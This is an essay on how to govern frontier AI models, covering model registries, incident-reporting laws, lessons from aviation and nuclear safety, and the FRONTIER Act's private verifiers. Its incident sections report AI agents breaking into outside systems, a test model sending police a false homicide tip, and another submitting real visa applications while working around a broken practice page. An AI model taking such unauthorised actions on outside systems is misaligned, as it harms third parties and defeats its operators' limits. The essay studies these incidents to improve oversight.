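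Public testing would spare hundreds of companies from repeating the same work. The declaration covers a gap in the EU's one-third rule, since removing a model's safeguards can take a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it. Inspectors could check the declaration by comparing hashes. A mismatch might only mean that the company had compressed the model, so the company would have to keep a record of its changes.

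Thomas's registry is much stronger than a list because deploying an unregistered model would be illegal. A slow agency could therefore keep a harmless model off the market for months. A body that only monitors could let companies deploy a new open-weight model as soon as they registered it, while the agency kept the power to order its removal from commercial hosts. That would be faster, but it would leave a dangerous model available until someone tested it. Congress could limit the wait to models that are above the compute threshold or have a parent above it, and let the rest go straight onto the registry.

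## How could the body collect and investigate reports of AI incidents?

The registers would show which models exist and where they run, but not when a model does something it shouldn't. The body would depend mostly on developers to report such incidents, and the laws now in force would produce very few reports. Most of their definitions of an incident require serious harm, which the known AI break-ins of 2026 did not cause. A useful system would require developers to report a much wider range of events and would protect candid accounts of what went wrong.

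### What developers must report now

California's SB 53 has required reports of "critical safety incidents" since January 2026. It lists four kinds:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and a person dies or suffers an injury as a result.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers an injury.
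- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to provoke such behavior do not count.

A catastrophe is a single event that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Only the fourth kind of incident can happen without harming anyone.

The EU's AI Act covers "serious incidents," meaning events that lead, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, adds fixed deadlines. A developer has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for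 a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The developer then updates the report at least every four weeks and files a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident.

| Law | Deadline | Who receives the report | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | State Office of Emergency Services; police or another safety authority for the 24-hour report | $1 million per violation |
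| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay," or 2 to 15 days under the code | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

California can fine only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a smaller frontier developer must report incidents but can't be fined for failing to. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) found that New York's law and a similar one in Illinois shorten the reporting deadline but keep essentially the same definition of a reportable incident, and that none of the year's AI break-ins had clearly met it. No federal law clearly requires such reports, though a House bill would give developers seven days to notify the Commerce Department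 (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026).

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and the Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. But Fischer and Presta point out that the European definition of a serious incident leaves it unclear whether OpenAI had to report the break-in at all, because nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed. Although the Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, it isn't binding.

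No official count of reports under any of these laws existed by early December 2026. California's emergency office must publish annual summaries from January 2027, but they will contain only anonymized totals.

### The White House demand

On October 9, 2026, a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, which its leaders said was "not optional." Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published the full statement in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The statement calls the duty "a critical national security obligation" but cites no statute. The only legal document it mentions is a memorandum of understanding with the leading labs, presumably the September accord that Trump had called "morally binding." The statement doesn't define an incident, and it sets no deadline in days and no penalty.

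At its first formal meeting six days later, the task force put Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, in charge of building a reporting system for the labs. It discussed no new laws or rules, according to a White House account relayed in Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

A president can order federal agencies to act but needs a statute to impose a general duty on private companies. Some existing statutes could support part of the demand. The Defense Production Act lets the government collect information from industry, and the Biden administration used it in 2023 to demand reports about large training runs. The task force did not invoke it. Agencies could also write a reporting clause into their contracts, but it would bind only companies that sell to the government. The Federal Trade Commission, whose chairman helps lead the task force, could treat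 a broken public promise to report incidents as deception.

Criminal law is less useful because the main federal anti-hacking statute requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, which is hard to show when a model acted without instructions.

The demand therefore rests more on political pressure than on law. In *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) called it "a striking assertion of federal authority," coming just weeks after Trump endorsed voluntary oversight. Companies still have good reason to comply, since the government had already used export controls to force an Anthropic model off the market. But such pressure depends on who is in office, and the statement doesn't make clear which events a company must report.

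On October 16 three federal agencies published voluntary guidance with much better definitions. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that a "control incident" occurs when an AI agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator set. It counts even if nobody outside the company notices. The definition excludes events in which an attacker tricked the model into misbehaving. A "near-miss" stops short of a control incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. An AI statute could adopt most of this wording.

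### How aviation, nuclear power and the grid treat blame

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning those at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting program in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976 the FAA transferred the program to NASA, which has no power over pilots, and it became the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's analysts read each report, call the pilot if something is unclear, then remove the names and add selected reports to a public database. If a report reveals an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA without identifying the pilot.

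The FAA cannot use these reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents and crimes. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days avoids a fine or suspension even if the FAA learns of it some other way, provided the FAA has not found another violation by that pilot in the past five years. The system receives more than 100,000 reports a year. Airlines must instead report accidents immediately to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates but cannot fine anyone.

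The nuclear industry relies more on peer pressure. Eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, a valve stuck open at a similar reactor in Ohio, but the lesson never reached the operators in Pennsylvania. After the accident, the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which has no statutory powers. It circulates reports of equipment failures and mistakes among the plants. It also sends inspection teams, which include staff borrowed from other power companies, to grade each plant about every two years.

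INPO keeps the grades from the public, but the chief executives learn one another's results, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. A badly run plant therefore loses standing among its peers and may pay more for insurance. This pressure does not always make a plant improve. INPO criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut it down in 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty.

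NERC tries to both learn from incidents and enforce standards within one organization. When part of the grid fails, it asks the companies involved to analyze the event, and it publishes the lessons without naming the companies. It also expects each company to check whether it broke a standard and to report any violation. For cyberattacks and physical threats, NERC runs an information-sharing center whose staff may not give NERC's enforcement staff any information they receive from companies.

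### How much goes unreported

NERC's experience shows that a narrow definition of an incident can result in no reports. Until recently, its cybersecurity standard required a report only if an attack had compromised or disrupted a task needed to keep the grid reliable. Utilities reported no such incidents in 2015 or 2016, although a federal response team dealt with 59 cyber incidents in the energy sector, including oil and gas, in 2016. In 2018, FERC ordered NERC to widen the standard to cover attempted attacks. California's definition of an AI incident resembles NERC's old one, so a low count in the state's first summary would be poor evidence that little went wrong.

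Even a broad duty to report fails if staff don't recognize a reportable event. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department estimated that hospitals' reporting systems captured only 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. In most of the other cases, staff had not considered the event reportable.

AI developers may not know that an incident happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 records of model activity, which turned up three cases of models breaking into outside systems. The search missed a set of records, which Anthropic found in August while collecting material for the independent evaluator METR. Those records contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then scanned 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no further incidents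 as serious.

Less than three weeks after publishing that result, Anthropic found the false police tip. The two findings are consistent, since the scan was looking for break-ins and Anthropic considers the tip far less severe, but they show that what a company finds depends on what it decides to look for. The body should therefore set minimum rules for monitoring and keeping logs, because a reporting deadline doesn't help with incidents nobody has noticed. The episode also supports outside investigation, since preparing records for METR exposed the gap.

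The body could also collect reports from those affected by AI incidents. On November 12 the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). The body could compare those reports with the developers' own.

### Can one body take confessions and impose fines?

An incident report is most useful when it explains which safeguard failed, who knew, and when. As Hoefer notes, those details are just as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. The government has sent mixed signals about liability. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that in October the administration was embracing legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. According to an undated news item from a software vendor, Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability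 to Boost Incident Reporting*, the task force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. If that is right, the task force has moved some way toward the aviation model.

Copying NASA's reporting system outright would not work. Deleting a pilot's name is enough to conceal their identity because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. With only a dozen frontier developers, a competitor could often guess the company from a description of the AI model and the test. The aviation system also protects individuals who made honest mistakes, while an AI developer is a company that chose its own safeguards. If reporting brought full immunity, a developer could spend less on monitoring and escape penalties by reporting incidents after they happened.

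A better solution is to split each report in two. A short, compulsory notice would give the facts: what the model did, when, to whom, and when the company found out. Enforcement staff could use this notice. A longer analysis would explain the causes, but the body could not use it to fine the company, and plaintiffs could not use it in court. The underlying logs would stay available to both enforcement staff and plaintiffs, as an audit firm's ordinary working papers do. A company that lied or destroyed evidence would lose the protection for its analysis.

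The notice would have different deadlines for different events:

| Event | Deadline | Protected from penalties? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm, or a real risk of it, to people or outside systems | 24 hours, to those affected and to the body | Only the analysis |
| A model acts on an outside system without permission, or gets around its controls, with no serious harm | 24 hours to those affected, 72 hours to the body | Only the analysis |
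| Near miss | Monthly | Yes |

The reporting deadlines have to let companies submit incomplete information. Fischer and Presta recount that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting for its internal investigation to finish. The body could also keep a list of emergency contacts at government agencies, so that companies don't send urgent reports to a general inbox.

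One body can both collect compulsory notices and enforce the rules. Near-miss reports are more like pilots' reports of their own mistakes, and the FAA's failed first attempt to collect those suggests that near-miss reports should go to a body without enforcement powers. The October guidance already invites companies to share them with NIST, the federal standards institute, which cannot fine a developer. But Thomas's July plan would turn CAISI, which is part of NIST, into the supervising agency. Congress would then have to keep the near-miss program in a different part of NIST, or separate it from enforcement as NERC does with its information-sharing center. Employees should also be able to report confidentially through the same channel.

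Developers could investigate minor incidents themselves, with the body checking their work. The body's staff should lead investigations of serious incidents, unless the body had tested the model and missed the problem. In that case, the supervising agency should appoint outside investigators, because the body would otherwise be judging its own mistake.

### The false police tip, from detection to publication

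On the night of July 18, 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invented and carried out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page, about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia, had a police tip form, which the model used to submit a message claiming to recall "someone matching the description" near the scene. The page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that its instructions banned destructive submissions but "did not rule out form submissions."

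The tip landed in spam, and the police never investigated it. They didn't know about it until Anthropic contacted them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic found the tip in its logs on September 28 (Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive*, 2026) and told the police on October 7 (CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*). The police called the delay unacceptable. They learned of the tip 81 days after it was submitted, and Anthropic itself didn't know about it for the first 72 of those days.

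| Step | What happened | Under the proposed process |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | September 28 | An automatic alert in July, when the test model submitted a form on a live site |
| Police learn of it | October 7 | Within 24 hours of detection |
| Notice to the regulator | No regulator; Anthropic briefed the White House | Within 72 hours |
| Warning to other developers | October 9, in a public report | Within a week, without naming the company |
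| Analysis of causes | October 9, in the same report | Within 30 days, protected |
| Public report | October 9, without naming the police department | Within 60 days, naming the developer |

Anthropic published its findings eleven days after detection, well ahead of this timetable. The proposed process would have made its biggest difference in July.

The case falls outside California's definition of an incident, because nobody was harmed and the model did not deceive Anthropic to escape its controls. A small model might also fall below the compute threshold, so the reporting duty should cover every model a frontier developer runs. Whether the case was a "control incident" under the federal guidance is debatable, because Anthropic's instructions could be read as allowing the model to submit forms. The statute should therefore count any false submission to a government or emergency service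 as an incident, whatever the model's instructions were.

After receiving the notice, investigators would ask for the test's instructions and logs, and for a search of similar tests on live websites. That search should have turned up tests in May and August in which an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice visa form found the State Department's real one and submitted 20 applications. The Philadelphia test's instructions had a gap, while the visa model worked around a practice page that would not load. But in both cases Anthropic had connected a test to the open internet, and no alarm caught the submissions at the time.

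Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until its monitoring could "reliably catch behaviors like these." The body could test the monitoring before Anthropic restored access. Its staff might stage 50 forbidden submissions to dummy websites and count how many set off an alert within a day.

Anthropic would owe nothing for the false tip if its monitoring had met the body's rules. But waiting nine days to tell the police would have broken the 24-hour deadline. Enforcement staff could prove this from the two dates in the notice, without opening the protected analysis.

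The body would also have to decide when its public report should name the organizations affected. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic withheld those names, partly at the organizations' request and partly to avoid exposing flaws in their systems. The task force, however, wanted "immediate and full transparency" toward the public. A tip form reveals no security flaw, so the body could name the police department as soon as it had alerted the detectives on the case. Anthropic's report also describes models running commands on servers through a basic software flaw. In that case, the body should withhold the server owners' names until they have fixed the flaw.

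## Would a government agency or licensed private auditors do better?

A federal agency would be harder for AI companies to control than a body like FINRA, and its legal authority to block a model would be clearer, but a president could steer it more easily. Licensed private auditors could supply scarce expertise without a large new bureaucracy, but the most detailed bill before Congress would have each developer hire its own auditors. Industry can fund either arrangement, so they differ mainly in who hires the inspectors and who acts on what they find.

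### The case for an agency that can block a model

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that the government should regulate frontier models much as the FAA regulates aircraft. Any model above a compute threshold would have to be tested in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk in any of these areas.

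Amodei used to favor disclosure rules alone. He accepts that regulators often know too little to make good tradeoffs, and that a law written before a danger takes shape can create paperwork without addressing the real risk. The hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview persuaded him that the dangers had arrived.

Amodei would accept testing by either a government agency or private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects, as long as the government can stop a release. OpenAI's plan, published eight days earlier, does not give the government that power. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the plan's evaluator cannot block deployment either.

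The main concern in the September letter to the Senate from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organizations is trust. The signatories complain that companies have not been open about incidents with unreleased models, and that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to." They want mandatory independent audits, examination of models before both internal and external use, and freedom for states to add stricter rules. They did not ask for a new agency, so Congress could satisfy them with private auditors if the government wrote the standards.

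The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal, is the bill closest to a pure agency model. It would create a testing program in the Energy Department and require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department's laboratories, unlike the SEC, already employ weapons scientists with security clearances.

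Aviation shows that a government regulator can depend heavily on the companies it oversees. The FAA does not have the staff to check every part of an airliner, so it authorizes manufacturers' employees to do much of the certification work. Boeing employees did this for the 737 MAX, whose flight-control software contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. The FAA could have refused to certify the aircraft, but its engineers had incomplete information about the software. An AI agency with similar legal powers could be just as dependent on AI companies.

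### New York charges developers for a public office

New York is about to try a government office funded by industry. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act creates the office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's rulemaking and enforcement powers as broad.

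Large developers must file disclosure statements with the office and pay pro rata assessments that fund its work, according to the *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. The office has no board, so funding it does not give a company a board seat. The department already charges banks and insurers for their supervision in much the same way.

The office will collect incident reports from developers and the public, as well as summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from internal models. It must publish annual reports from 2028. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a developer can meet the incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that the office has accepted as equivalent, as long as it sends copies to New York.

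The office will be a better test of industry funding than of supervision, because it has no program of routine inspections like the PCAOB's and will mostly read what companies send it. It may face less pressure to protect local employers than the state bank supervisors who were lenient with local banks, because most of the leading developers are based in another state, California.

### Private verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

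The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026 by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would put a new Under Secretary of Commerce in charge of rules and leave most of the checking to private organizations. Its requirements increase with company size. The financial thresholds cover the previous three years and include affiliates.

| Tier | Who is covered | Main duties added |
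|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish a safety framework; hire a compliance auditor every year; register and pay a fee |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier for continuous assessment |

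A company must meet both the spending and earnings thresholds to enter a higher tier. One that had spent $20 billion on models for its own use and earned nothing would stay in the lowest tier, where it would have to report incidents but would not have to be audited.

The compliance auditor checks whether a developer followed its own framework. The verifier (an "independent verification organization" in the bill) judges whether the framework is good enough. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a more useful model can pass with more risk.

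The developer chooses both the auditor and the verifier. It may pay the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the result, and neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial stake in the other. The verifier has the more important job, but the bill leaves its payment terms to the Under Secretary's rules on conflicts of interest. The registration fee covers only the cost of running the register.

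A verifier must report at least every six months. Its report goes to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't soften it first. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier what it plans to fix, and the verifier then has seven days to judge whether the plan is enough. By day 30 the developer must send the Under Secretary the key findings and the verifier's opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the original report. State attorneys general can also request the reports.

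The bill itself does not require the developer to carry out the recommended fixes, although the Under Secretary's rules could require corrective action in some circumstances. A developer could meet the reporting duty by explaining on time why it would do very little. The pressure to make the fixes would come from publicity and from the Commerce Secretary's power to suspend a model.

That power covers development and internal use as well as release, but only for an "imminent catastrophic risk," meaning one that is present or impending and meets the same casualty and damage thresholds as California's law. A verifier that finds one has 72 hours to refer it. The Secretary can issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, then a final order for 90 days, which can be renewed based on new findings. Violating an order costs up to $10 million a day. Amodei would let the government act earlier,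 on any unacceptable risk in the four areas.

The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophe. This is clearly a response to improvised interventions like the export controls on Fable 5. An administration could still get around this limit by giving a different reason for the restriction.

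Two other provisions of the bill have had too little attention. The first would let the Under Secretary raise the compute and money thresholds but never lower them, so dangerous models would fall below the thresholds as algorithms improve. The second would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for transparency, audits or incident reports on catastrophic risk. Despite the word "new", the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists California's, New York's and Illinois's existing acts as targets, so New York's office could lose most of its work soon after opening.

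### Does it matter who hires the auditor?

The theory behind licensed verifiers comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in 2019. *Regulatory Markets* (2026) returns to the idea. In such a market, the government decides what outcome it wants, licenses private regulators and requires companies to hire one. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better ways of reaching the outcome. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* similarly praises the bill for not writing into law detailed technical standards that could soon be out of date.

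Competition among private auditors helps only if the government can see which ones are doing badly. Otherwise the easiest way to win customers is to be lenient. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment there. For one group of factories, auditors were assigned at random, were paid a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met pollution limits, and the factories went on to pollute less. The experiment made these changes together, so it cannot show how much random assignment alone contributed.

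The FRONTIER Act includes a version of the repeat measurements, since the Under Secretary can order another assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings. The Under Secretary must also revoke a verifier's license if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix. That gives verifiers a good reason to record the problems they find. But catastrophes are rare, so a lenient verifier might keep its license for years unless the Under Secretary ordered repeat assessments often.

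The bill also makes verifiers immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, with an exception for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Few firms would take the work without some protection, but this immunity is so broad that a careless verifier would have little to lose except its license.

### The case against any gatekeeper

David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI," referring to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licenses. Amodei replied that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to assume all regulation slows technology down, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026).

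There is a serious argument that officials who approve AI models will lean toward delay. They will be blamed if they approve a model that later causes a disaster, but if they delay one that would have helped find a drug, the patients who lose out will never know. A rule that starts as a quick safety check therefore tends to collect further steps.

In the same essay, for example, Amodei complains that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through regulatory review, partly because regulators assume that most candidates will fail, and he warns that AI-designed drugs will overwhelm the system. He wants regulators to be less cautious about the products of AI than about AI itself, but he does not explain what would stop an agency that regulates models from becoming as slow and cautious as the one that regulates drugs.

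The other complaint is that rules protect incumbents, because a fixed cost weighs more heavily on smaller companies. If a verifier charged $30 million a year, a developer at the bottom of the FRONTIER Act's top tier, with $10 billion of spending over three years, would pay 0.9% of that spending. A developer that had spent $1 billion over the same period would pay 9%. The tiers exist to avoid this, and Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, said they would spare smaller companies "unnecessary federal red tape," according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Delay is harder to fix with tiers. A three-month hold on a release could ruin a newcomer with one model, while Google could keep selling its other products.

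Some critics object to the audits themselves. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about the "aggressive auditing regime and data-sharing requirements" in an earlier proposal. Some conservatives also dislike the industry-run alternative. In 2025 the same outlet published a call to abolish FINRA and similar bodies as an "administrative state inside the administrative state."

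Supporters of regulation can cite a finding, reported in Thomas's April Lawfare article, that 80% of American adults want the government to regulate AI safety even if progress slows. That shows people will accept some delay, but not that a particular delay is worth it.

The sceptics' argument is strongest against requiring approval before release. It is much weaker against registers of chips and models or a duty to report incidents, because these do not delay releases. The FRONTIER Act falls between the two, since a developer can release a model without waiting for its verifier.

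### Where Congress stands

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. Members had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). By mid-September, 11 had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported no consensus and a president still opposed to regulation. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the FRONTIER Act after its July 23 referral to two House committees.

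The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then dies, and its sponsors have to introduce it again.

### Five tests

| Test | Supervised industry body | Federal agency | Licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise and pay | Market salaries, close to the industry | Lower pay unless Congress allows more, but access to secrets | Market salaries, possibly too few qualified firms |
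| Independence from industry | Depends on the board and the levy | Strongest on paper | Weak while developers choose their verifier |
| Independence from politicians | Moderate | Weak since *Slaughter* | Stronger for findings than for enforcement |
| Legal durability | In dispute | Strong on who holds power, weaker for individual rules | Strong, because officials decide |
| Speed of creation | Fast if it adopts an existing body | Slow if new, about a year inside an existing department | Suspension power at once, first assessments after two years or more |

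An industry body can pay more than a government agency because Congress limits government salaries, but Congress could exempt an AI agency from those limits. It already lets the SEC and the main banking regulators pay more than most of the civil service, and it could also fund an AI agency through a levy and let it hire faster. Politics would still limit salaries, because the president earns $400,000 and few members of Congress would vote to pay a civil servant Thomas's benchmark of $1 million.

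*Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, a summary of Thomas's April plan, answers critics concerned about independence from industry by noting that companies already influence AI policy through opaque lobbying. It argues that an industry body would replace this with a formal public process. An agency would not end the lobbying either, but it would keep developers off the board and out of the vote on its leaders.

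Political control is the agency's main weakness. Amodei wants safeguards against favoritism and arbitrary decisions but does not describe them in the essay. The FRONTIER Act has several: written reasons, expiry dates, a hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order, and notice to Congress within three days. These all guard against a Secretary who uses the power too readily. But if the Secretary ignored a verifier's warning about a favored company, nobody could force the Secretary to issue an order. State attorneys general could sue over missed reports or false statements, but they could not suspend the model.

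An agency would avoid the litigation over private power that the horse-racing authority has faced, but its rules would still be vulnerable to lawsuits. *Governing AI Without Agencies* explains that courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, and that companies can challenge rules that newly harm them. Under a 2024 Supreme Court decision, the usual six-year limit for such a suit starts when the rule first injures the company, so a developer founded in 2030 could challenge a 2027 rule well into the 2030s. Clear definitions in the statute would protect the rules more than any choice of institution.

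The verifiers' role is legally sound because they only report. The Secretary issues the orders, and the Attorney General has to go to court to collect a fine. The bill's riskiest clause prevents courts from reviewing a provisional order until a final one replaces it, except on constitutional grounds, so a developer could lose up to 45 days of sales before a court hears any other challenge.

The verifiers would be slow to start. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Developers would then have a year from the first license to hire a verifier, and the first report could take another six months. Together, these steps could take two years, not counting the time needed to issue a license. The PCAOB was also a new organization, but it began limited inspections of the largest audit firms about a year after Congress created it.

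### Mixing the models

The three options are easier to combine than their supporters suggest. An agency could keep the registers of chips and models while private inspectors visited the companies. The agency would assign each inspector from a licensed pool and pay the fee from a levy, as in the Gujarat experiment. The FRONTIER Act would come close to this if it let the Under Secretary choose the verifier and widened the registration fee to cover the verifier's bill. With five developers in the top tier at $30 million each, the levy would need to raise $150 million a year.

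A second hybrid lets the developer choose its verifier and has a public body inspect the verifiers. American auditing has worked this way since 2002, with good results in the PCAOB studies. The FRONTIER Act provides for licenses and repeat assessments but sets no fixed schedule for inspecting the verifiers. Adding one would cost much less than inspecting every developer, because there might be only three or four verifiers. With so few, however, it would be hard to take a license away.

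Congress could also keep the states involved. New York's office could receive the same reports as the Commerce Department and look for problems that a federal official preferred to ignore. The FRONTIER Act gives state attorneys general a similar role, but a state's lawsuit has to pause while a federal one over the same violation is pending, so a weak federal case could delay a strong state case.

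Letting each developer choose between an industry body, an agency and a private verifier would be worse than using any one of them alone. All three would compete for developers' fees, as the savings banks' regulator competed for fees before 2008.
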